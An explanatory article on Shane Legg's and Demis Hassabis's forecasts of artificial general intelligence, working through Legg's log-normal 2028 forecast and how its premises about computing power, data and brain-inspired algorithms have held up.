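# DeepMind founders' forecasts of artificial general intelligence and how consistent they have been

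## The founders, their company and how to read a forecast

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg and Hassabis have repeatedly said in public when they expect AGI to arrive. From 2009 Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at about 50%, and he did not raise that estimate until November 2026. Hassabis first said AGI was "decades" away, later said five to ten years, and in October 2026 said two to three years.

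AGI is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. A single system could play chess, translate a text, and work on a physics paper or a novel.

A forecast date for AGI means little without the definition behind it, because researchers and companies disagree about where the bar lies. By September 2026 some of them thought AI had already cleared it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, announced that the AGI era had begun when his company released its model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg thought this premature. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), relayed his view, reported in the Financial Times, that Astra did not meet even OpenAI's own definition, which requires AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. DeepMind's definition requires all the cognitive abilities of the human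 brain. Legg's figure for 2028 refers to a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which is roughly what a typical person can do.

### The founders

Hassabis came to AI through games. He grew up in north London, was the second-best chess player in the world for his age at 13, wrote the hit video game *Theme Park* in his teens, and ran his own game studio from 1998 to 2005. Then he started a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). According to Hodson's 2019 magazine profile, *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis felt that an understanding of the human brain was the last thing he lacked before he could start on AGI.

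Legg, a New Zealander, had a background in theory. In the early 2000s he and the researcher Ben Goertzel brought the term "artificial general intelligence" into use, and his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, dealt with theoretical models of extremely intelligent machines. He met Hassabis in 2009 at UCL, where he held a research post. His forecast of 2028 also dates from 2009, shortly before the company was founded. By 2023 his title at Google DeepMind was chief AGI scientist, and he still held it in September 2026.

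Suleyman had been a friend of Hassabis since their youth. He ran the applied side of DeepMind, including its health division, until he moved to a policy job at Google at the end of 2019. In 2022 he co-founded another AI company, Inflection AI, and in March 2024 Microsoft made him chief executive of its new consumer AI organisation, Microsoft AI (Microsoft, 2024). The other two founders, Legg and Hassabis, stayed at DeepMind, and the forecasts that people associate with the company are theirs.

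### The company

DeepMind first appeared in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The "Singularity" is the runaway growth in machine intelligence that some futurists expect to follow AGI. Hassabis gave a talk there about building AGI, with the company's logo in the corner of his opening slide. Hodson writes that he stalled just before saying "AGI", which gives some idea of how the ambition sounded at the time. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis recalled that many people in 2010 had thought of general AI as far-fetched science fiction, decades from reality.

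He had also gone to the summit to find money. Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference, had said at the previous year's summit that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. His strong wish for AGI to come soon is worth keeping in mind when reading the founders' forecasts.

Hassabis formally founded DeepMind on 15 November 2010. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use intelligence to solve everything else. One older school of AI had tried to write out the rules of thought by hand, and another wanted to reproduce the brain's physical networks in a computer. Hassabis proposed to borrow the brain's general methods instead, above all its ability to learn from experience. DeepMind therefore relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for the results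 of its actions, and trained its systems on games because games have scores.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives the price as $600 million, while other reports range from $400 million to $650 million. Hodson also writes, citing one unnamed source, that the two sides signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If the source was right, the founders took the prospect of AGI seriously enough to negotiate over it during the sale, when few people in the industry discussed it.

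The company's best-known successes came in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go about a decade before experts had expected a machine to do it, and in 2020, when its model AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of proteins. Hassabis received a quarter of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein work, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis*. In 2019, current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson anonymously that they doubted the approach behind AlphaGo would lead to AGI, because the company trained its systems in simulated worlds with clear rewards and the real world seldom offers any.

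In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months before, and Google wanted to move faster. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, responsible for Google's most capable general AI systems, as he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, explained in *Google DeepMind*. From then on, when Hassabis spoke about AGI, he also had a flagship commercial product to deliver, the Gemini family of models.

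He gave up that post on 5 August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over daily leadership as senior vice president. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive.

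Hassabis wrote that he was making the change because he felt AGI to be "close at hand" and wanted time for the big picture. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target. The company had also lost several senior people to competitors, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis. Both accounts may well be true. But "close at hand" gives no year or probability, and the letter had to reassure employees, which makes it a poor source for a forecast.

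Six weeks later, Google and Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays and debate about AGI's effects on society. Legg is its managing editor and leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. In their introductory essay, quoted in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), the three wrote that researchers in the field "will likely change their minds" as more evidence comes in. Legg changed his own figure two months later.

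### What a probability by a date means

A forecaster who gives a new technology "a 50 percent chance by 2040" thinks it is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as to arrive later or never. The 50 percent is the sum of the chances for every year up to and including 2040, so it is not a prediction that the technology will arrive in 2040 itself.

A single outcome cannot prove such a forecast wrong, because it is compatible with AGI arriving in 2033 or in 2070. One can check a weather forecaster by taking all the days given a 50 percent chance of rain and counting whether it rained on about half of them. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check an AGI forecast this way. Outsiders can instead examine the reasons behind the number and whether the forecaster changes it when the evidence changes.

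There is also more than one way to reduce a range of possible dates to a single date. For example, an engineer forecasting when a new railway line will open might judge nine outcomes equally likely, with the project taking 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11 or 18 years.

| Years from now | Chance that the line opens in that year | Chance that it has opened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 11% | 44% |
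| 4 | 11% | 56% |
| 5 | 11% | 67% |
| 7 | 11% | 78% |
| 11 | 11% | 89% |
| 18 | 11% | 100% |

The *mode* is the most likely date. Here it is two years from now, because three of the nine cases fall there and no other year has more than one. The *median* is the date with half the chance on each side. Here it is four years, because four cases are earlier and four are later. The *mean* is the average weighted by probability. Here it is six years, because the nine numbers add up to 54, and 54 divided by 9 is 6. So the engineer could answer "two years", "four years" or "six years" without changing her mind, and if a newspaper printed one of these without its label, readers wouldn't know which measure it was.

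The mean, median and mode differ because the line can't open much sooner than in two years but could open very late. If the slowest case took 36 years instead of 18, the mean would rise from six years to eight, while the median and mode would stay the same. If the line never opened in the slowest case, the mean couldn't be calculated, but the median would still be four years. That makes the median, the date by which an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, useful for forecasting something like AGI, which some people think may never come.

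Legg used a *log-normal distribution*, a smooth curve with this kind of long right tail. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a symmetrical bell curve, so the chances are symmetrical around the median in ratios rather than in years. If the median wait is ten years, for instance, a wait of less than five years is exactly as likely as one of more than twenty. The mode always comes first, then the median, then the mean.

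### Fixed dates and years away

A fixed-date forecast names a calendar year, such as "by 2040", while a years-away forecast names a distance from the moment of speaking, such as "ten years away". The two are interchangeable on the day they are made, but not when they are repeated later. Someone who said "ten years away" in 2015 and again in 2025 moved the predicted date from 2025 to 2035 without changing the wording. Someone who had said "by 2025" in 2015 would have had to admit that the forecast was wrong, or at least that the date had changed.

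A forecaster can be consistent while repeatedly saying that an event is the same number of years away, and sticking to a fixed date doesn't prove consistency. In the railway example, suppose three years pass without the line opening and the engineer learns nothing else. Four of her nine cases have dropped out, and the ones that remain are 4, 5, 7, 11 and 18 years from the original start. Their median is seven years from the start, which is now four years away. She said "four years away" at the beginning and should say it again, though she has not revised any of her assumptions.

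If she had instead stuck to her first date, she would now be saying that the line has an even chance of opening within one year. That could be right, but only if she had received good news, such as the tunnels being finished early. Without such news, she would have failed to account for the three years that had passed without an opening. The less likely a forecaster originally thought an early arrival was, the less they have to correct when the early years pass without one.

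Legg has forecast a fixed date, 2028, and by late 2026 he had kept to it for about seventeen years, though AGI had not yet arrived by his own standard. Hassabis has mostly said how many years away AGI is, usually as a range with no probability attached, so it is unclear whether "five to ten years" was a rough range around his median estimate or the limits of what he thought plausible. Legg's forecast has stayed constant while Hassabis's has drifted, and either pattern could reflect careful updating, habit, or the interests of a company that has been promising AGI since 2010. Are these forecasts as stable as people often say, and if so, why?

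## Legg's original forecast, 1999 to 2011

Legg forecast AGI for 2025 before he changed the date to 2028. He used to review his predictions each year on his personal blog, and in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) he wrote that for the last ten years he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". He added that when AGI did arrive, sceptics would deny it. When OpenAI's president announced the AGI era in September 2026, Legg was among those who denied that AGI had arrived.

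The forecast dates to 1999, ten years before that post. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he made the prediction while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He took it seriously enough to return to university in 2003 for his doctorate. The forecast is therefore about a decade older than DeepMind, so Legg can't have invented it to raise money for the company. But he did have a stake by the time he refined it. Replying to a reader of *The Teenies* (2010), his blog post about the coming decade, he mentioned that he and a few colleagues were looking for someone to fund their own project.

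### What he wrote

In December 2009 Legg gave a probability distribution instead of a single year. His most likely year was still about 2025, but his expected value, or mean, was 2028. He explained that he had not become more pessimistic, and that the probability he assigned to the 2030s raised the mean. He also gave a "90% credibility region" of 2018 to 2036, a range he thought 90 percent likely to contain the true date, and linked to David McFadzean's graph of the prediction.

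A year later, in "Goodbye 2010", Legg called this his "longest running prediction". He said it had been consistent since 1999, and he now specified a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. On 31 December 2011 he again left the prediction unchanged, repeating the mean and mode "under the assumption that nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". He added a prediction of an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years.

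Legg's forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2028 comes not from any of these passages but from a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in advanced AI. Alexander Kruel, who was emailing a set of questions to AI researchers, asked him by what years he saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

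Both 2011 statements are conditional, although Legg had attached no such condition in 2009. The condition lowers the overall probability that the forecast implies. Someone who accepted Legg's even chance but also saw a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe stopping AI research before 2028 would have to put the overall chance at 45 percent. TIME left the condition out when it reported the forecast, as people usually do.

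### Working out the curve

The mode, mean and starting date are enough to reconstruct a log-normal curve. Legg didn't give a starting date, but a natural choice is the end of 2009, just after he worked out the numbers. If every date refers to the end of that year, his mode is 16 years after the start and his mean is 19 years after it.

Let *m* be the median wait and σ the spread of the curve (strictly, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the wait). Every log-normal curve obeys two rules:

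mode = *m* × e^(−σ²)

mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

Dividing the mean by the mode gets rid of *m* and leaves an equation for the spread:

mean / mode = e^(3σ²/2), so σ² = (2/3) × ln(mean / mode)

For Legg's numbers, the natural logarithm of 19/16 is 0.172. σ² is two thirds of that, or about 0.115, so σ ≈ 0.338.

The rule for the mean also gives the median, which is 19 × e^(−0.057), or about 17.9 years. That puts it at the end of 2027, between the mode and the mean.

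On the bell curve of the logarithms, the mean wait lies σ/2 standard deviations above the middle, or 0.17 in this case. About 57 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, so Legg's curve implies a 57 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028.

A 90 percent interval with 5 percent at each end extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. Since 1.645 × 0.338 = 0.557, and e^0.557 ≈ 1.745, the interval runs from 17.9 ÷ 1.745 to 17.9 × 1.745. That is 10.3 to 31.3 years, or roughly 2019 to 2040.

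The curve is too flat to be summarized as "AGI in 2025." The most likely single year is 2025, with a probability of only about 7 percent. Nearly a third of the probability lies between 2030 and 2040, which Legg gave as the reason for his higher mean.

Starting the clock in a different year changes the spread but hardly moves the middle:

| Clock starts at the end of | σ | Median | Chance by the end of 2028 | 90% interval, equal tails |
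|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.27 | 2027 | 55% | 2017 to 2043 |
| 2009 | 0.34 | 2027 | 57% | 2019 to 2040 |
| 2011 | 0.36 | 2027 | 57% | 2020 to 2040 |

If Legg's dates referred to the middle of each year instead of the end, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would be about 60 percent, counting from the end of 2009. None of these choices moves the figure far from 50 percent.

If Legg had already held this mode and mean in 1999, the curve would have put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2011 at less than one in a thousand. Its absence in those twelve years was therefore almost no evidence against his forecast. The passing of time gave him no reason to move the date, although other evidence might have. His consistency up to 2011 is thus weak evidence of how he would behave once the likelier years arrived.

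### The early and late ends

Legg's published range of 2018 to 2036 differs from the range of 2019 to 2040 calculated from his mean and mode. One likely reason is that statisticians choose 90 percent ranges in more than one way. The calculation above cuts 5 percent off each end. Another method takes the shortest range that contains 90 percent of the probability, which on this lopsided curve covers earlier years, where the probability is densest.

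The shortest range containing 90 percent of the probability in Legg's reconstructed curve runs from about 2018 to 2038, with 2 percent before it and 8 percent after it. Legg gave a range of 2018 to 2036, so the lower ends agree and the upper ends differ by two years. He didn't say which kind of range he meant, and he may have read the numbers off a graph, so it is a guess that he meant the shortest one. Either way the mismatch is small, because his range contains about 87 percent of the reconstructed curve.

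Some readers at the time credited Legg with a 95 percent chance by 2045, and one of them cited the graph as confirmation. The reconstructed curve reaches 95 percent in 2040 and 98 percent by 2045. The readers' figure would be odd if Legg had left only 5 percent beyond 2036, because the chance would then have reached 95 percent nine years earlier. It makes more sense if he left more than 5 percent beyond 2036, as in the shortest range, but it still suggests a somewhat longer tail than his mean and mode imply.

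His answers to Kruel differ from the curve by much more:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's answers on LessWrong, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Log-normal curve with mode 2025 and mean 2028, starting at the end of 2011 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

The answers do fit a log-normal curve of their own. Counted from 2011, they are waits of 7, 17 and 39 years. The second is about 2.4 times the first and the third about 2.3 times the second, so the ratios are nearly equal, as a log-normal curve requires. But this curve's spread is about 0.67, nearly twice the earlier curve's. Its mode would be about 2022 and its mean about 2032.

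So in the same year Legg described two different curves while saying that his prediction had not changed. The curves are similar in the middle but differ in the late tail. In his answers to Kruel he left a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would take until after 2050, whereas on the curve with a mean of 2028 that chance is below 1 percent. Kruel's conditions can't explain the gap, because he had asked Legg to assume no wars or disasters and favorable political and economic development, which should have made a very late arrival less likely.

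The early end has a similar problem. In *The Teenies*, Legg predicted that the AGI projects of the 2010s would produce small systems that learned to do some interesting things but were "nowhere near human level intelligence". That fits the curve he had published a few weeks before, which puts the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2019 at about 4 percent. It fits less well with the 10 percent chance by 2018 that he gave by email. People are usually worse at judging the ends of a distribution than its middle, and Legg may not have thought hard about either end when he answered the email.

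### How the mean became an even chance

People began simplifying Legg's forecast within weeks. The blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, put "2025!" in the headline and wrote that Legg predicted human-level AI "around the year 2025 to 2028". Those years were the peak and the average of Legg's probability curve, not a range he had given, and the curve put the chance of human-level AI arriving from 2025 through 2028 at only about 27 percent. Al Fin also reported the much wider range of 2018 to 2036.

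Later retellings mostly gave Legg's forecast as an even chance by 2028. TIME correctly attributed this to the LessWrong interview. But a press story that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* attributed the "50–50 chance" to Legg's blog at the end of 2011, where he had given a mean of 2028. The two are easy to confuse because many people treat a mean date and an even-chance date as the same thing, and Legg had used 2028 for both.

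A log-normal curve can't have both its mean and its median at exactly 2028. If the mean is 2028, the chance reaches 50 percent in 2027 and 57 percent by 2028. If the median is 2028 and the late tail is as long as the one Legg described to Kruel, the mean is about 2032. For a forecast made nearly twenty years ahead, a difference of one year in the median or seven percentage points hardly matters, so it is fair to say that Legg gave human-level AI about an even chance by 2028.

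TIME's account also blurs the history by reporting that Legg had predicted a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 more than two decades earlier. Legg said in 2009 that he had estimated 2025 throughout the previous decade, and that he arrived at 2028 when he tried to be more systematic. He regarded the two dates as the same belief in different forms, and the curve supports this, because its peak stayed at 2025.

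### What "human level" meant

Legg's forecast was much more precise about the date than about the event. In 2009 he wrote of "roughly human level AGI" without defining it or giving a test that would settle whether it had arrived. When Kruel asked how quickly a human-level system might improve itself, Legg replied that "human level" was "a rather vague term". He wrote that a machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and that which things it was good at would make a big difference. He also said researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it.

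Legg also used the term AGI differently from many people today, who use it to mean a human-level system. He applied it to any system that learns to do many things, whether weak or strong, so he could write in *The Teenies* of "small AGIs" far below human level. His forecast was specifically for human-level AGI.

Two remarks give some idea of how high Legg set the bar for AGI. When a reader of *The Teenies* suggested that machine translation would have a strong impact in the 2010s, Legg answered that translation was already quite good, but that removing the last few percent of errors would require a computer to understand the world. He said people might not truly solve the problem until they had "something quite close to AGI". Until then, he thought, trained humans would be cheaper, more reliable and more accurate at most tasks. When Kruel asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI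 within five years, Legg said it would be "getting close" if a machine could learn to play a very wide range of games directly from what it perceived, and could transfer its understanding from one game to another.

Both remarks describe signs that AGI is near, not AGI itself. Minimal AGI is a later and much clearer standard, which refers to a typical person and rules out surprising failures. It is a reasonable reading of "roughly human level", but Legg had not spelled it out when he chose the date, so neither his critics nor his defenders can show whether he has lowered his standard since 2009.

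He was at least clear that the date did not refer to superintelligence. He told Kruel that the people who built a human-level system would probably also scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that only then would the machine be likely to improve itself. He didn't know how fast that would go, saying it "could be very fast, could be impossible". The distinction was easy to miss. Tim Tyler, an independent writer on AI, commented under the 2009 post that his own estimate and Legg's appeared to agree to the year. But Tyler's curve in *How long before superintelligence?*, which peaks around 2025, is for the arrival of machines vastly smarter than people in most domains. The two forecasts were therefore for different events, though they were close because Tyler expected such machines to follow soon after human-level AI.

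### How people received it

The sharpest criticism came from Carl Shulman, in the first comment under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. Shulman doubted that other people with similar ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would make similar predictions. If they didn't, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he could be 90 percent confident in an 18-year window.

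Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about the growth of computing power, the main grounds for his own forecast. The ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named a counterexample, the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who knew both fields well and disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90 percent figure. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He said that Tenenbaum's discipline, cognitive science, was unlikely to contribute much to AGI, but when Shulman pressed him, he admitted that he had not had much exposure to it.

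Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. He objected more to the narrowness of Legg's range than to the date, and Legg replied, in essence, that the people who agreed with him were the ones who had studied the right subjects. In his answers to Kruel two years later, Legg gave a range of 32 years, from 2018 to 2050, for just the middle 80 percent of the probability. This wider range is much easier to defend, whether or not Shulman had persuaded him.

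It was also hard to find out what researchers really thought. Legg told another commenter that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the subject out of their papers because they feared other academics would call them cranks. The people who did answer surveys tended to be enthusiasts, and even they expected a longer wait than Legg. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists the median date for an even chance of AGI as 2035 among Kruel's interviewees and 2040 among participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that the conference group was probably highly selected for optimism.

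People outside those circles often reacted with disbelief. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI in DeepMind job interviews to see how applicants responded, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both thought he was "pretty crazy" to predict human-level AI so soon. By 2023 both had changed their minds and expected it within five to twenty years.

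The writer Gwern Branwen described a similar change of mind in *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Between 2004 and 2010, when "dates like 2028 seemed impossibly far away", Branwen was highly sceptical of people who expected intelligence to follow once computers were powerful enough, and thought their reasoning resembled numerology. By 2020 Branwen had concluded that they were right, and credited Legg for the accuracy of his 2009 predictions. Legg's date for human-level AI was still eight years away, so Branwen could only be crediting his intermediate predictions, above all that computing power would keep growing exponentially.

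## Legg's reasons and how they have held up

Legg based his forecast on the reasoning in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) more than on the date it predicted. Kurzweil later recalled, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, that he had predicted in the book that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Legg explained the reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, and said he had formed his view around 2001, two years later than his blog posts imply.

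Kurzweil had convinced Legg that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Legg reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use the computing power and data more valuable, so more people would look for them. Better algorithms would then make computers and data more valuable, which would attract investment and produce more of both. He thought researchers would very likely find such algorithms. He expected that during the 2020s they would be able to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that "big things would start to happen" around then that would eventually lead to AGI.

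By 2009 he had added neuroscience to his case. He was working among neuroscientists at UCL, and in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he described the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". If the brain were a working design, learning more about it would narrow the search for the right algorithms.

Legg wrote a lot about the brain in his 2009 post and nothing about training data, but in 2023 he talked a lot about data and hardly mentioned the brain. He may not have revised his reasons in hindsight, because Patel had asked how he first arrived at the forecast, and he learned most of his neuroscience after that. But by 2023 he knew how large language models worked, so the 2009 post is better evidence of what he foresaw.

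### Computing power

In 2009 Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years, as measured by LINPACK, a benchmark that times a machine solving a large set of linear equations. He predicted that the trend would roughly continue and reach about 10^18 FLOPS, or calculations per second, by 2020. His forecast was for the single fastest machine, though some people retell it as a prediction that such speeds would be commonplace by then.

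Legg was about two years too early. The Japanese computer Fugaku, which led the world ranking from 2020 to 2022, reached 0.44 × 10^18 FLOPS, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD-powered Frontier supercomputer ranked as fastest in the world* (2022). In June 2022, Frontier became the first machine in the ranking to pass 10^18, with a score of 1.102 × 10^18, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that, by many accounts, China already had two such machines, one of them for more than a year, but had not submitted either to the ranking. If so, Legg was off by about a year.

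His projection for the following decade looks much worse on the same benchmark. He wrote that the world was heading towards 10^20 FLOPS before 2030, even if growth slowed a bit after 2020. The leader in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) is LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS. The record has doubled in four years, growing about 19 percent a year. It would have to triple every year to reach 10^20 by the end of 2029, and at the recent pace it would reach that level in about 2048.

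LINPACK is a poor guide to the computing power available for AI, though. It requires very precise arithmetic, while neural networks work well with less precise numbers, which chips can process much faster. On a benchmark that allows some less precise arithmetic, Frontier reached 6.86 × 10^18 operations per second in 2022. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, has a peak speed of about 10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 H100s into one cluster in Memphis, with a combined peak of about 10^20. No cluster runs at its peak for long, because chips spend time waiting for data, but by this looser measure the AI industry reached Legg's figure more than five years early.

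Computing power grew mainly because companies spent more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. It puts the improvement in hardware for the same money at 1.5 times a year and the growth in spending at 2.5 times a year. Over ten years, those rates make the hardware about 58 times better and the budget about 9,500 times bigger. Nobody could have predicted that budget from trends in chip performance. Legg's argument from incentives does predict at least that spending would rise, since companies spent the money once they had algorithms that made good use of it.

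Legg also picked the right kind of hardware. He noted in 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about 10^13 calculations per second, and that such cards had made deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, learn about a hundred times faster. A reader called Aron objected that the brain runs on 30 watts and that something must be "fundamentally amiss" with how computers were developing. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency, so a chip with a hundred times as many cores, each running at a tenth of the speed, would do ten times the work for the same energy. He wrote that graphics cards were moving in that direction, towards the brain's style of computing, which uses huge numbers of slow units. Laboratories now train nearly all large AI models on graphics processors or similar parallel chips.

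Legg was too optimistic about desktop computers. The blogger David Wood described a talk Legg gave in London in October 2009 (*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, 2009). In it, Legg assumed that desktop machines capable of 10^15 calculations per second would be widely available by the early 2020s. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2022, the RTX 4090, peaks at about 8 × 10^13 in single-precision arithmetic, which Legg's 2009 figure was based on. It comes close to 10^15 only in much lower-precision arithmetic.

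### Data

Legg's threshold of more data than a person experiences in a lifetime was a good guess. He told Patel in 2023 that models had just reached it and called this "the first unlocking step". By then, they had far exceeded a lifetime's worth of words. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 80 years takes in about 580 million words. Genewein and colleagues mention training collections of up to three trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 4,000 lifetimes of words. The comparison overstates the gap, because people also spend those 80 years seeing, hearing and touching things.

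Legg seems not to have foreseen where the data would come from. Today's leading models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had written, much of it from the internet, and nothing in his 2009 post suggests he expected this. The program he described in his London talk, MC-AIXI, learned by acting and collecting rewards. Without being told the best strategies, it had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of *Pac-Man*, and its developers were teaching it draughts.

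Patel pointed out that Legg's 2008 thesis had suggested measuring a machine's intelligence by whether it could fill in missing words in a text, which is nearly how developers train language models. Legg answered that recent progress was "very aligned" with the thesis. The thesis built on the work of his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, who had described an ideal general agent called AIXI. AIXI starts from a perfect method for predicting sequences, which no real computer could run, and adds search and a reward signal. On this view, building an excellent predictor is much of the work of building AGI.

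That counts in Legg's favor, since few people in 2008 had a theoretical reason to expect so much from prediction. But he had proposed filling in words as a test, which is very different from training a model on a large part of the internet. He didn't include such training when he listed promising research a year later.

The growth of data is also the premise most likely to fail next. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of new high-quality text later this decade. AI systems can write more, but models that train naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get around this by having models practise in simulations, or by using extra computing power to improve a model's answers before training on them. Both methods use computing power to produce data, so if they work, Legg's argument will depend only on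 computing power continuing to grow.

### Algorithms and hints from the brain

Legg's London talk ended with what he called the Halloween Scenario for the early 2020s. It assumed fast desktop computers, powerful algorithms like deep belief networks, and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then build brain-like AGI designs, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers. The nightmare was that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make the result safe.

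Laboratories did run promising algorithms on enormous computers, but the designs were not very brain-like. Legg's two expectations about the brain are best judged separately, because he was much more hopeful about one than the other.

Legg had little hope that neuroscientists would soon explain the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. He called it "the really tough nut to crack" and doubted that research on it would help AGI projects for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would instead produce "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" within ten years to play the role of the cortex. These are many-layered systems that learn how sequences unfold and can produce likely continuations.

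That is a fair description of a large language model. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most such models, in 2017, well within Legg's ten years. But he was wrong about which line of research would produce them. He named deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models and slow feature analysis as candidates, and none of them became the basis of today's leading systems.

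He was much more confident about how the brain learns from reward. It appeared to use temporal difference learning, in which a learner adjusts its prediction of future reward whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than expected. Leading experts told him that they already had a pretty good idea of how the brain's reward learning works and would understand it within ten years. When a reader asked what neuroscience had to offer AGI, Legg replied that many people had told him reinforcement learning was irrelevant to AGI, and that the brain's use of it was "a good hint" that they were wrong.

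The brain's use of reinforcement learning was a good hint. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training language models, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to need as much computing power as text prediction, or more. But computer scientists had worked out temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning, before neuroscientists found signs of it in the brain, so the brain evidence mostly confirmed an existing method. Reinforcement learning also became central to language models only after text prediction had given them a broad knowledge of the world.

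Legg also wrote that as such hints accumulate, the space in which a working design is known to exist "contracts exponentially". If each hint ruled out half of all possible designs, ten would leave about one in a thousand. This reasoning is sound if the hints are correct and independent, but they only narrow the search for designs that resemble the brain. Other designs may also work. The transformer owes very little to neuroscience, and researchers following Legg's hints would have searched elsewhere.

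By 2023 he was using the brain mainly to identify what models lacked. He told Patel that a model's context window, the text it can consider at one time, resembled working memory, and that its trained connections resembled the cortex. He said models had nothing like the hippocampus, which lets a person remember a name the day after hearing it once. He thought adding this ability would require a change in design, but he saw no big obstacle to it.

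### The proto-AGI prediction

In December 2011, Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, which is easier to check. He defined it as a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed". It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

The closest match was Gato, which his own company, DeepMind, published in May 2022. It was a single neural network that could play video games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

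| Part of the prediction | Separate systems at the end of 2019 | Gato, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vision | Yes: networks recognized objects in photographs | Yes: it captioned images and played games from the screen |
| Basic sound processing | Yes: networks transcribed speech | No: it did not process sound |
| Basic movement control | Yes: OpenAI's robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube | Yes: it stacked blocks with a robot arm |
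| Basic language | Yes: OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs | Barely: its replies were often shallow or wrong |
| Simple problems, including new ones | Within narrow areas | Partly: it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes, but usually needed extra training for new tasks |
| Essentially learned | Mostly | Yes |
| All in one system | No | Yes, apart from sound |

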